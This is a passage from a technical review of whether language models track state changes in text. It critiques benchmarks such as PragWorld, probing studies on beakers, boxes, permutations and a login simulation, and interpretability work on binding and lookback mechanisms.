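Robust accuracy should be low for a model that always says "no", but only if each group has at least one version where the answer is "yes". On the synthetic split, Llama-3.2-1B answered just 22% of "yes" questions correctly, yet its robust accuracy was 48%, compared with 14% on the manual split. Many of the synthetic groups must therefore have "no" as the correct answer for every version. This makes the manual split the better test, although about two thirds of its edits also leave the answer unchanged.

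Many of GPT-3.5's errors come from questions about whether somebody is sure of something, such as "is Lucas sure about where the apples are?" GPT-3.5 answered "no" to all 90 of these in the manual split. The correct answer was "yes" for 57 of them, which account for 39% of its 145 errors. These questions are about a character's state of mind, as in false-belief stories, and have little to do with tracking objects. A model could track the apples correctly and still fail them by applying too high a standard for "sure".

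Pronouns seem to matter less than the ambiguous "them" in the conversation about Noah suggests. In a check on GRICE items, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 47 of the 71 questions (66%) that required working out what a pronoun referred to, and 72 of the 129 (56%) that didn't.

Vashistha and colleagues also tested whether models remember what a conversation mentions. They cut 15 conversations off at different points and asked 364 yes-or-no questions about the people and objects in them, with the correct answers split evenly. Llama-3.1-8B got 85% right and had only a slight preference for "no". They call this a probing experiment, but they only asked the model questions and did not use a classifier to read its activations. The result suggests that the model can take in most of a conversation and answer "yes" when the question is straightforward.

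### Training on edited conversations

Fine-tuning on the synthetic split improved every model's robust accuracy on the manual split. Llama-3.2-3B went from 20% to 49%, Qwen2.5-7B from 38% to 55%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 49% to 59%. The manual split is a reasonable test because it is separate from the synthetic split, although both derive from GRICE and CICERO.

Llama-3.1-8B seems to have improved mostly because it lost its preference for "no". Its accuracy rose from 55% to 79% on "yes" questions and fell from 95% to 84% on "no" questions. It gained 11 points on answer-preserving edits but only 2 on answer-changing ones, where one would expect a larger gain if it had become much better at following changes. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 9 or 10 points on both, so training may also have helped it follow edits.

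### Looking inside the models

In the patching test, Vashistha and colleagues copy activations from the edited run into the original run at all the tokens that line up between the two. Write $x$ for the original conversation with its question, $\hat{x}$ for the edited one, and $\hat{y}$ for the correct answer to the edited one. The direct effect of layer $\ell$ is then

$$\text{DE}_\ell = P(\hat{y} \mid x,\ \text{layer } \ell \text{ patched from } \hat{x}) - P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

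They use only pairs where the model answers the edited version correctly and gives the opposite answer for the original version, so that each pair has a change of answer to explain.

In one example, patching the fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini made little difference up to layer 16 and a large difference at layer 17. In another, the jump came between layers 14 and 15 for both Phi and Qwen2.5-7B, but for Llama-3.1-8B the effect rose suddenly at layer 5 and fell steeply between layers 15 and 16. Vashistha and colleagues chose these examples individually and give no average over the dataset, so the layer numbers may not hold for other conversations.

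The patch also covers many tokens at once. If these include the last token before the answer, a patch at a late layer can carry over an answer the model has already computed. A jump at layer 17 would then show that the model had computed "yes" by that layer, but not where, or whether, it represents oranges as being in the garage.

In the ablation test on Phi-3.5-mini, zeroing a layer's MLP lowered accuracy for three useful layers (2, 9 and 16) and raised it for seven harmful ones (5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31). Vashistha and colleagues suggest that the harmful layers contain spurious signals or shortcuts. These layers affected "and"/"or" edits most and swaps least.

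The definition sets no minimum effect size, so a layer counts as harmful if zeroing it corrects even one more answer than it spoils. The rise in accuracy could also come from the yes/no bias. Phi-3.5-mini gets 34% of "yes" questions wrong but only 14% of "no" questions, so zeroing a layer that pushes towards "no" could improve its accuracy without affecting how it tracks state changes.

Vashistha and colleagues then used these labels in training, in two ways. Useful Layer Amplification attaches a small classifier to the MLP output of each useful layer and trains the model so that these classifiers can predict the correct answer. Harmful Layer Suppression adds a penalty on the size of the harmful layers' MLP outputs. In full, the training loss is

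$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha L_{\text{amplify}} + \beta L_{\text{suppress}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $\alpha$ or $\beta$ was 0.001 in the reported runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, after either treatment, zeroing any single layer lowered accuracy, so no layer counted as harmful any more. The same was true of Phi-3.5-mini after amplification.

This is a weak test of whether the treatment helps with edits. It shows that the retrained model relies on all its layers, but it measures ordinary accuracy, and robust accuracy would be more relevant. Vashistha and colleagues also label the layers by accuracy "over the entire dataset", score the retrained models on that dataset, and describe no held-out data for choosing layers. They apparently selected and scored the layers on the same items, which can inflate results just as picking a probe's best layer on the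 test set can. If the dataset includes the synthetic split, the retrained models were also scored on examples they trained on.

### Do fragile answers mean fragile representations?

Vashistha and colleagues take low robust accuracy as a sign of "brittleness of the LM's latent world models", and describe robust accuracy as a measure of whether information is decodable. These interpretations go further than their evidence. A wrong answer could mean that the model failed to represent the edit, but it could also result from a bias toward "no" or a strict reading of "sure", even if the model represented the edit correctly. Separating these cases would require a probe trained on the edited fact itself, which the study doesn't include. The closest equivalent is the set of small classifiers in Useful Layer Amplification, which learn to predict the answer and serve only as a training aid.

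It is also unsafe to infer the reverse, that a correct answer means the model has a representation a probe can read. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested eight open models on pairs of dialogues about tasks such as booking a hotel or restaurant. Both dialogues in a pair mention the same two values, such as two prices, and only a final cue determines which one the user now wants. A model passes a pair if it chooses correctly in both dialogues. The pass rate ranged from 2.7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 72.1% for Llama-3.1-70B.

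Qwen2.5-7B answered 43% of single dialogues correctly. If its two answers in a pair were independent, both would be right 19% of the time, but both were right less often than that. The model usually gave the same value whichever cue it saw, which is right for one dialogue and wrong for the other. We would expect this from a model that ignores the edit, and it is much easier to detect with pairs whose correct answers differ than with PragWorld's mixed groups.

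Dokme and Heck also trained linear probes to read which value was current, at the last token before the model responds. The probes were right only 51 to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet on the dialogues the probe got wrong, the three best models still chose the correct value 76 to 82% of the time. For these models, a wrong probe reading usually did not mean that the model had missed the change.

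### Would a paraphrase have changed the answer too?

When an answer changes after an edit, the change in meaning may not be the cause. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't affect the diagnosis. For comparison, they paraphrased one sentence of each question instead. An 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Without the comparison, the 14.9% could be mistaken for gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference that was statistically significant (p = 0.04) but small.

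The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether patients could manage their condition at home. The model changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a complete rewrite would therefore make the edit's effect look too small.

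Asking the same question several times measures how much the answers vary by chance, but it is not an adequate substitute for a comparison with paraphrases. Yang and colleagues tested gender and style edits on two Llama models. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than chance variation, but in only two of those 14 was the effect also larger than that of paraphrasing.

The method can detect large effects. After the gender swap, Yang and colleagues also asked "Is this patient male?", a question whose correct answer changes with the swap. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 87% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 96%, which is 84 and 96 points more than after a paraphrase. These models therefore follow an edit reliably when it changes a simple fact stated in the text.

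PragWorld has no paraphrase baseline. To get one, researchers could replace "he didn't" with "he did not" in the oranges example and count how often the answer changes. The benchmark's answer-preserving edits can't serve as this baseline, because most of them change some fact, such as how many strawberries there are. Without a baseline, we can't tell how many of the failures come from misunderstanding the edit and how many from a general tendency to change answers when any word changes. That tendency could also explain some successes on answer-changing edits.

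A paraphrase baseline can be too high because a paraphrase may slightly change the meaning. Yang and colleagues point out that a null result then means only that the edit had no more effect than the paraphrases. Flip rates also miss changes in confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities when they are available.

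Accuracy can drop sharply when a model must answer every paraphrase of a question correctly, even though the paraphrases change no facts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right, but only 25.0% right across all paraphrases. For GPT-4o, the figures were 19.8% and 7.6%. Average accuracy can also stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) found for edits to logic problems. In that paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more stable than the smaller open models, but its answers still flipped on the harder problems.

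### Results for newer models

Gu and Chen (2026) report the closest recent equivalent of robust accuracy in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. They wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question and four reformulations, and a model passes a family only if it gets all five right. One base question gives two premises, that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. A reformulation might replace the first premise with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", or ask whether the ground is *not* wet, which reverses the answer.

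| Model (April 2026) | Base questions | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The models Gu and Chen tested do far better than those in PragWorld, but the tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Most of Gu and Chen's edits change the logical form of a question, while PragWorld's change what happened in a conversation. On simple negation, which reverses the answer, every model passed in 92 to 99% of families.

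GPT-5.4-mini's main weakness was the reversed "if" rule, where it answered both the base question and the reformulation correctly in only 72% of cases. It did so in 99% of cases when the only change was to the passive voice, so general sensitivity to wording can't explain the difference. Gu and Chen's passive-voice test serves as a paraphrase baseline, which PragWorld lacks.

More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4's at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations but fell from 92% to 20% on those about "all" and "some". There it was too cautious, which is a different fault from missing a "not". It answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and each of those answers was wrong by the benchmark's labels.

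Some edits make a question unanswerable, so the model should object instead of answering. Golsefid (2026) tested this in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, using 100 grade-school maths problems and four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models handled paraphrases, typing errors and format changes well. But when an edit gave the problem an impossible premise, all four tended to calculate an answer anyway. They did much better when the edit removed necessary information.

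Training can widen the accuracy gap between edits that preserve the answer and edits that change it. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked small models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words, using puzzles about which of two things a chain of premises leads to. Each of the 345 puzzles had two edited versions, one with the same answer as the original and one with a different answer. Across three points in training, accuracy on the answer-preserving edits rose from 79% to 87% and then 97%, while accuracy on the answer-changing edits fell from 63% to 43% and then 21%. A model that had learned to ignore the edits would show the same pattern, and a test with only answer-preserving edits would have shown steady improvement.

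## Do hidden activations hold the state after it has changed?

In 2021, Li, Nye and Andreas published the first influential evidence that language models track a changing situation. They used linear probes to read the contents of beakers, and the state of a text adventure, from the activations of BART and T5. Later tests, mostly on models that process text only from left to right, found much less evidence of such tracking. In these models, a probe often can't read the updated state until a question about it appears in the text.

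### Beakers and text adventures

Each text in Alchemy, the beaker dataset, opens with a description in a fixed form, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", and continues with instructions written by people. Li, Nye and Andreas made the other dataset with TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and collected 4,000 playthroughs for training. They fine-tuned each model to continue these texts, then froze its parameters and trained the probe.

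For each beaker, the Alchemy probe chooses between statements such as "the first beaker has 1 red". The model being probed turns each statement $\phi$ into a vector $e(\phi)$. The probe also takes $h_b$, the average of the activations over the opening description of beaker $b$. It learns a matrix $W$ and picks the statement with the highest score:

$$e(\phi)^\top W h_b$$

Slides by Andreas (2021) show a probe's accuracy on each single word of the opening description. The probe predicted a beaker's final contents best from the word for its original colour, getting 74.3% of beakers right in BART and 67.9% in T5. The description comes before the instructions, so this works only because BART and T5 process text in both directions.

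The activations also affected what the models wrote. The patching experiment that led T5 to treat two beakers as empty had a similar effect on BART, raising the share of continuations consistent with two empty beakers from 20% to 58%.

### The beakers that nobody touched

An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, and many therefore still hold their initial contents. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) notes that later work traced most of the 2021 accuracy to trivial cases like these.

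The published figures set a minimum for the probe's accuracy on beakers that changed. The T5 probe was right about 75.5% of all beakers, and 62.7% of beakers had not changed. Even if it was right about every unchanged beaker, the other 12.8 points must come from changed ones. Changed beakers make up 37.3% of the total, so the probe was right about at least 34% of them. Some of those could be correct by chance, since some final states are more common than others.

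Scoring all the beakers together avoids the problem, because a reading is then correct only if it includes every change. The no-change baseline therefore scores zero. The probe got all the beakers right in 14.3% of cases for T5 and 7.6% for BART, compared with 0.4% for a network with random weights. In TextWorld, it scored 53.8% for T5 and 48.7% for BART, compared with 9.7% for the no-change baseline. So the activations reflected some changes, but the probes missed many, and the score per beaker made the probes look more accurate than they were.

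The same choice of measure affects another of the paper's conclusions. Li, Nye and Andreas attribute the result mainly to pretraining, because a T5 that had never been fine-tuned on Alchemy still got 74.1% of beakers right. But only 4.3% of its readings were fully correct, less than a third of the fine-tuned model's share. Fine-tuning may therefore have mattered a good deal for the beakers that changed.

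Researchers have since moved to the task about objects in seven boxes, which makes the trivial cases easy to separate. Each text describes up to 12 operations, and the model must then predict what a box contains. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) groups its results by the number of operations that affect that box. If there are none, the model can copy the answer from the opening description.

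### One box or all seven?

Tang and colleagues used the boxes to test whether a model builds up the state of all seven boxes as it reads, or gathers the relevant facts only once the text names the box in question. Their texts end with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

They read the activations at the final "the" with three sets of linear probes. Each set has one probe for each of the 100 objects that can appear:

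- A **global probe** predicts which of the seven boxes holds the object, or that none does.
- A **local probe** predicts whether the object is in the box that the unfinished sentence names.
- A **mention probe** predicts whether the text mentions the object at all.

Suppose a clock is put in Box 2 and never moved, and the text ends with a question about Box 1. The global probe for the clock should give Box 2, the local probe "no", and the mention probe "yes".

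In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy at every layer on objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, and the mention probes also did well. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. So the activations at the last token carry plenty of information about the box in question and about which objects exist, but little about what is in the other boxes.

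The gap between 30% and 90% overstates the contrast, however. A global probe chooses between eight options and a local probe between two. Accuracy also flatters a local probe, because "no" is usually the correct answer. The table therefore adds two stricter measures for CodeLlama-13B, at three places in the text:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Objects in the box that it finds | "In the box" readings that are correct |
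|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in each earlier sentence | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Box number in the unfinished sentence | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| The final "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy is about the same in the first and last rows, but the other two columns improve greatly at the final "the". The model seems to assemble most of what the probe can decode at the two words after the box number, "contains the". Tang and colleagues also probed the other tokens of the unfinished sentence and the full stop before it, and none did better than "the".

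At this position, the next word should be an object in the box, so a local probe may be reading only the answer the model is about to give. Boxes with two or three objects could help check this, because the model can name only one object next. If the probe also finds the others, it is reading more than the next word.

The models also often got the task itself wrong. With this prompt, CodeLlama-13B gave the full contents of a changed box correctly at most 23% of the time, partly because it rarely said so when a box was empty. Llama-3.1-70B was correct between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations. Two worked examples in the prompt raised this to between 57% and 91%, but the probes used the prompt without examples. A model that often answers incorrectly may not have worked out the full state, so repeating the global probes with worked examples would be a fairer test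 of whether a capable model does.

### Does the state change from layer to layer?

A model could also identify the relevant box first and then apply the operations one at a time in successive layers. If the text puts a watch in Box 1 and then moves an apple there, an early layer would represent the box before either operation, a later layer would add the watch, and a still later layer would add the apple.

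To test this, Tang and colleagues trained prior-state probes at the final "the". One set reads whether an object was in the box before the last operation that affected it, another whether it was there before the last two, and so on. If the model works through the operations in order, probes for earlier states should be most accurate in earlier layers. The researchers used only texts where the model had given the right answer.

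Tang and colleagues found no such ordering in either CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. The probes for earlier states had no consistent advantage in earlier layers. Some accuracy on these states is expected even if the model never represents them, because a box's contents are mostly the same before and after an operation. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel, and they use a "remove tag" to explain how it then discounts an object that the text has removed.

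### Where the value was written, or what it became

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, also probed models on the boxes task. Probe accuracy was between 0.54 and 0.87 for the original contents but only between 0.00 and 0.29 for the updated state. Such a probe is useful only while the state stays the same, because after an answer-changing edit it would mostly give the old state, even if the model went on to answer correctly.

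Their results with Python programs were more positive. Six models had to track a variable's value through a program. A probe recovered the correct value far more often than guessing among the values in the prompt would, even on programs where the model's prediction was wrong. On those programs, the probe also favoured the correct value over the most recent one by a factor of 5.5, so recency doesn't explain the result.

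Two things limit what this shows about updating. The probe never did better than the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, so it found nothing that was missing from the model's output. It is also unclear how much the models had to compute. Ravulapalli and Chadha say the correct value does not appear on the surface of the prompt, but their baseline guesses among values that do. Tracking which of several written values a variable ends up with is easier than computing a new one.

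On real programs, four code models correctly answered 70 to 75% of questions about a variable's final value, but the probe did no better than a guess among the values in the prompt. In a third test, on predicting a program's output, probes read the given input at 13 to 16 times chance and the computed output at only 3 to 5 times chance. As with the boxes, probes read written values more easily than computed ones. The models made just 7 to 12 errors each in this third test, too few to say much about the cases where they went wrong.

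### Models that do compute the state

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found clear evidence of computed states in models trained to track them. The task is to follow a set of objects through a series of shuffles, or permutations. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120. They generated a million sequences of 100 shuffles and trained small models, mainly Pythia-160M, to give the current order after every shuffle.

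Applying one shuffle per layer would not get far, since Pythia-160M has only 12 layers. But shuffles have a useful property, which is that two of them in a row are equivalent to a single larger one. A model can therefore combine them without knowing the order that they started from. In the associative algorithm, the first layer combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. If $a_t$ is the shuffle at position $t$, then after layer $\ell$ the activation at that position represents

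$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_t$$

which is the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ shuffles. Seven layers are enough for 100 shuffles, because $2^7 = 128$.

If a model works like this, the share of positions where a probe can read the current order should roughly double with each layer, and Li, Guo and Andreas found this pattern. They also ran a patching test, in which they changed the first shuffle and then restored the original activations for a stretch at the start of the sequence, one layer at a time. In deeper layers, restoring a short stretch no longer brought back the original answer, because the information had already moved to later positions. The stretch they had to restore grew exponentially with depth, as expected from the algorithm.

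Some of the models also used a shortcut based on parity, which is whether a shuffle is equivalent to an odd or even number of swaps. The overall parity of a series of shuffles doesn't depend on their order. These models computed parity in early layers and then worked out the rest associatively. With three objects, parity narrows six possible orders to three, and at about the second layer the probe gave the correct order a probability of about one third. Two copies of a model could end up with different methods just because they saw the training data in a different order. Models without the shortcut tended to handle longer sequences better.

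Adding one swap to a sequence always changes its parity, so in these models an early layer can encode that the order has changed well before the layer where a probe can read the new order. A probe that only distinguishes the original sequence from the edited one would therefore succeed at too early a layer and give the wrong idea of where the model computes the state.

### Why the permutation models differ

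The obvious difference is training. The permutation models were trained on 900,000 sequences to output the state itself. Tang and colleagues used models not trained on boxes, and a complete inventory of the situation would do little to help such models predict the next word in most of their training text.

Another reason, Tang and colleagues suggest, is that their texts name every object. To complete "Box 1 contains the", the model can find the objects linked to Box 1 and copy one. A permutation model can't find the current order by looking up a name, because every shuffle may move every object. In the boxes task, the model can ignore most operations because they affect other boxes.

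Ordinary language doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Li, Guo and Andreas also trained Pythia on instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3. Rotate the last item to the front." The model had to give only the final order, at the last full stop. Probes and patching again pointed to an associative method, and the pretrained version computed the state in early layers. So a model can learn to compute a state from sentences without being trained on every intermediate state. But these models were still trained on the task, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from that training and how much from using a task where copying fails. Training a model on the boxes and then applying global probes would help to separate the two effects.

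The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. In the associative algorithm, early layers at the last position represent the combined effect of the most recent shuffles, not the state before them, so prior-state probes wouldn't find an orderly series of earlier states in a permutation model either. The negative result of Tang and colleagues is evidence that the model doesn't apply operations one by one, but not that it doesn't combine them in groups.

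Better evidence against grouping comes from the earlier sentences of the boxes texts. If the model combined operations as it read, a probe at a box number should recover what that box now holds, but it mostly failed to. For Llama-3.1-70B, the probe found 51% of the objects, but only 15% of its "in the box" readings were correct. However, Tang and colleagues trained these probes only on the last layer, where the activations have to help predict the next token. They chose that layer because it worked best at the final "the", but a state needed for later sentences could be held in a middle layer. Probing the earlier sentences at every layer would show whether it is.

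### Keeping only what the task requires

A model may also track a situation well enough for its task while leaving out most of the details. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) gives the example of a text about objects in boxes. To say how many objects are in each box, a model needs only the counts. If it keeps only those, a probe for the location of one object, such as a key, would fail even though the model can do the task.

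They tested this with a planning task called REPLACE. The text describes a row of containers and the objects in them, and then a target arrangement. The model moves left or right, picks objects up and puts them down until the arrangement matches. Its activations could support several levels of detail. The most general is enough to predict how any action would change the containers. A coarser one keeps only how good each action is. Formally, it may treat two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ as the same if, for every action $a$,

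$$Q^*(s_1,a) = Q^*(s_2,a)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest total reward the model can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The coarsest level keeps only the best next action, such as which object to handle next and whether it lies to the left or right.

Llama-2-13B reached the target arrangement in 3% of cases when given examples in the prompt and in 88% after fine-tuning. Mistral-7B did so in 2% and 92%. In models that did well, the probes recovered features relevant to the goal better than a general description of the world. In pretrained models that performed almost at random, the probes recovered neither well. The probes were small two-layer neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes, so a simple non-linear encoding would not explain why they recovered the general description poorly.

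Li, Cao and Cheung use this to explain why earlier probing studies disagree. Small models trained on the board game Othello appear to represent the whole board, but they learn to predict the legal moves, and most of the board can be worked out from a list of those moves. Their task may therefore require nearly the full state. In the boxes task, a question about Box 1 requires only the contents of Box 1. The explanation fits the gap between local and global probes, although Tang and colleagues didn't train their models towards a goal.

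By this reasoning, a failed probe for an updated fact is hard to interpret unless the task requires that fact. For example, if small talk follows B's reply about the oranges, working out what is in the garage would do little to help the model predict it.

### A login page that locks

One small test found the updated state in Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations, even though no question had asked for it. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions with a login page and took no actions itself. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, while logging out resets the count. A session can be logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in violation of the rules. The text never names the current state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two.

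A linear probe read the state correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier that saw only the text. Some sessions contain the same events in a different order and end in different states. On these, the probe scored 80.8%, while a method that ignores order could score at most 60.4%. This shows sensitivity to order, but not necessarily step-by-step tracking. A rule based on the most recent login or logout would also use order and would often be right.

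The probe failed where the state depends on counting. In the sessions where order matters, its accuracy in choosing between "two failures" and "locked" was only 50.8%, about chance. Accuracy was not meaningfully higher at any other layer, and stating the rules in the prompt raised it only to 56%.

A wrong reading here could have two causes. The model may have miscounted, so that the probe correctly reads a wrong state, or it may have no count at all, so that the probe's reading amounts to a guess. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish these cases, because it was 79 to 93% on wrong readings. A split-half check therefore trained two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their readings wherever the original probe was wrong. The new probes should agree if the activations clearly represent a wrong state, and often disagree if they represent no definite state.

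The two probes agreed in only 34% of these cases. Even for the pair of states where they agreed most, the figure was 62%. This suggests that most of the errors were guesses by the probe rather than miscounts by the model.

In this check, the new probes could disagree because each has half as much training data, or agree because they learned the same irrelevant cue. Session length may have been such a cue. Right after the second failure, the original probe correctly predicted "two failures" 82% of the time. After five to eight uneventful turns, it did so only 10% of the time and mostly predicted "locked" instead. Random guesses would not drift so steadily in one direction. The activations may carry a signal about how long ago the last failure was, which the probe misclassifies as a lock.

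Still, comparing two probes trained on separate data takes little effort and belongs in any test of small edits. If a probe keeps outputting "no oranges" after "he did", the comparison can help show whether the activations represent the old state or no clear state.

### Where and when to look

The best single place to look for an updated state in a left-to-right model is the last token before the answer. In the boxes task, the state of the relevant box became much easier to read there, within two tokens of the box number. In the conversation about Noah, this means probing after "Did Noah leave oranges in the garage?" as well as at the full stop after "he did". If the probe succeeds only after the question, the model probably worked out the fact when it was needed, so a failure at the full stop alone doesn't show that the model missed the edit.

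Probes decode an object's state less accurately from earlier mentions of it than from the last one, even in models that read in both directions. In TextWorld, the T5 probe got the whole situation right 58.6% of the time from the last mention of each object and 51.5% from the first.

No single layer will suit every test. The local probes for CodeLlama-13B did best near the final layers, while the permutation models needed more layers for longer sequences. A single change from "didn't" to "did" may be readable at a much earlier layer than the result of several moves. Experimenters should therefore search all the layers separately for each number of changes.

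Probing the activations after the question again makes it hard to tell the state from the answer, though varying the question can reduce this problem. Another option is to put the question first. The model could then track the one relevant fact as it reads, and a probe could look for the change right after the edit, before the model has to answer. The boxes experiments always put the question last, so they don't show whether a model that knows what to track would update it sentence by sentence.

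## How does a model apply a change, and where does this fail?

Later sentences can't alter a language model's activations at earlier ones, so if a text puts a jar in Box 2 and later removes it, the activations at the first sentence still link the jar to Box 2. The model has to account for the removal later in the text, and in the boxes task it does so mostly when it reaches a question. For added objects, it uses the same kind of lookup as for objects that never move. For removed objects, it relies on a cruder signal that marks an object as gone regardless of which box it was removed from. This usually gives the right answer, but it causes errors that researchers predicted before testing for them.

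*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives one reason why models don't just keep a running state. If each state depends on the previous state and the next input, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$, then each state has to be in a deeper layer than the one before, and a long text uses up the layers. This doesn't apply to updates that can be combined, as in the shuffling task.

### Binding by order of mention

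A text might put some coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then end with "Box Z contains the". To continue with "coffee", the model needs a link between Box Z and the coffee, which researchers call a binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same internal label, or binding ID. The activations at "coffee" and at "Z" then each encode their own word and the shared label. When asked about Box Z, the model retrieves the object with the matching label.

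This label seems to consist largely of the order of mention. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) examined Llama-2-7B's activations at the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text introduced them. When they moved Box Z's activation one step along this direction, the model answered "stone", and after two steps it answered "map". The model sometimes repeated or skipped an object, but the direction clearly affected which one it retrieved.

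Order becomes less reliable in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of 20 groups such as "Ann loves pie". In Gemma-2-2B, order determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the order signal spread to neighbouring groups. There, the model also used the name in the question and a direct pointer to the answer. Nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters showed this mixture. These results matter for state changes because a boxes text with seven opening descriptions and twelve operations has 19 such groups.

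### Looking back for the answer

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of retrieval from beginning to end. In one of its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

They explain the model's answer by a pattern they call a lookback. The model copies the same reference, such as an order label, to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query vector $q_t$ and the address into a key vector $k_s$, and gives position $s$ a weight proportional to

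$$\exp\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. If pointer and address match, the weight is large and the head brings the payload forward.

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the steps for the question about Carla are roughly these:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" encode that she is the second character and the cup the second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of both labels as an address. The payload is the coffee's own label, "second drink".
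3. The labels for Carla and the cup also travel through the question to the last token, where they form the pointer. The match with the address brings back "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
4. The last token holds "second drink" from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses that label to fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence comes from a patching test. The researchers wrote a second story that reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. They then copied the activations at the last token into the run on the original story. Copying from after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying from layers 34 to 52 instead changed it to "beer", which is wrong in both runs. This would be expected if the copied activations represent "first drink",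 because the first drink in the original story is beer.

The result also affects which layer to probe. Between layers 34 and 52, a probe for the word "coffee" might fail at the last token even though the model has already selected the right drink. A probe for the order label would succeed there.

### Changing what Carla can see

The same study includes a one-word edit that changes the answer. Some stories add a sentence saying that Carla can or cannot observe Bob's actions. The correct answer for what she believes the bottle contains is "beer" if she can and "unknown" if she can't.

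Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a visibility lookback. The model forms a label for the relation at the visibility sentence and keeps one copy there as an address. The other copy goes to the question as a pointer, which retrieves information about the observed character.

Researchers tested this by copying activations from a "can" story into a "cannot" story. Copying only the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying only the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these layers, only copying both together changed the answer. The lookback explains this gap well, because if the retrieval happens between layers 24 and 31, changing only one side leaves a pointer that no longer matches its address.

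The content of the payload is less certain. Prakash and colleagues think it is the order label of the observed character, because the model needs access to the earlier sentences when it processes the visibility sentence. They describe this as speculation, and stories with only two characters can't confirm it or rule it out. Their main experiments use only stories that the model answers correctly and in which no character refills a cup. The experiments therefore show how a model finds a fact and how visibility affects the answer, but not how the model discards a fact that is no longer true.

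### Adding an object

The boxes task does include such changes. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. The text then puts a watch into Box 1 (PUT), removes the jar from Box 2 (REMOVE), and moves the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 (MOVE). Box 1 now contains the peach, the watch and the apple.

To find the attention heads responsible for PUT, Tang and colleagues used path patching, which copies activations along one route between components instead of replacing everything at a token. They followed Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, who had studied boxes whose contents never change. In that study, 72 heads of Llama-7B, in four groups, were enough to match the full model's accuracy of 66%. Tang and colleagues found four corresponding groups in CodeLlama-13B. For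 the watch, they work in this order:

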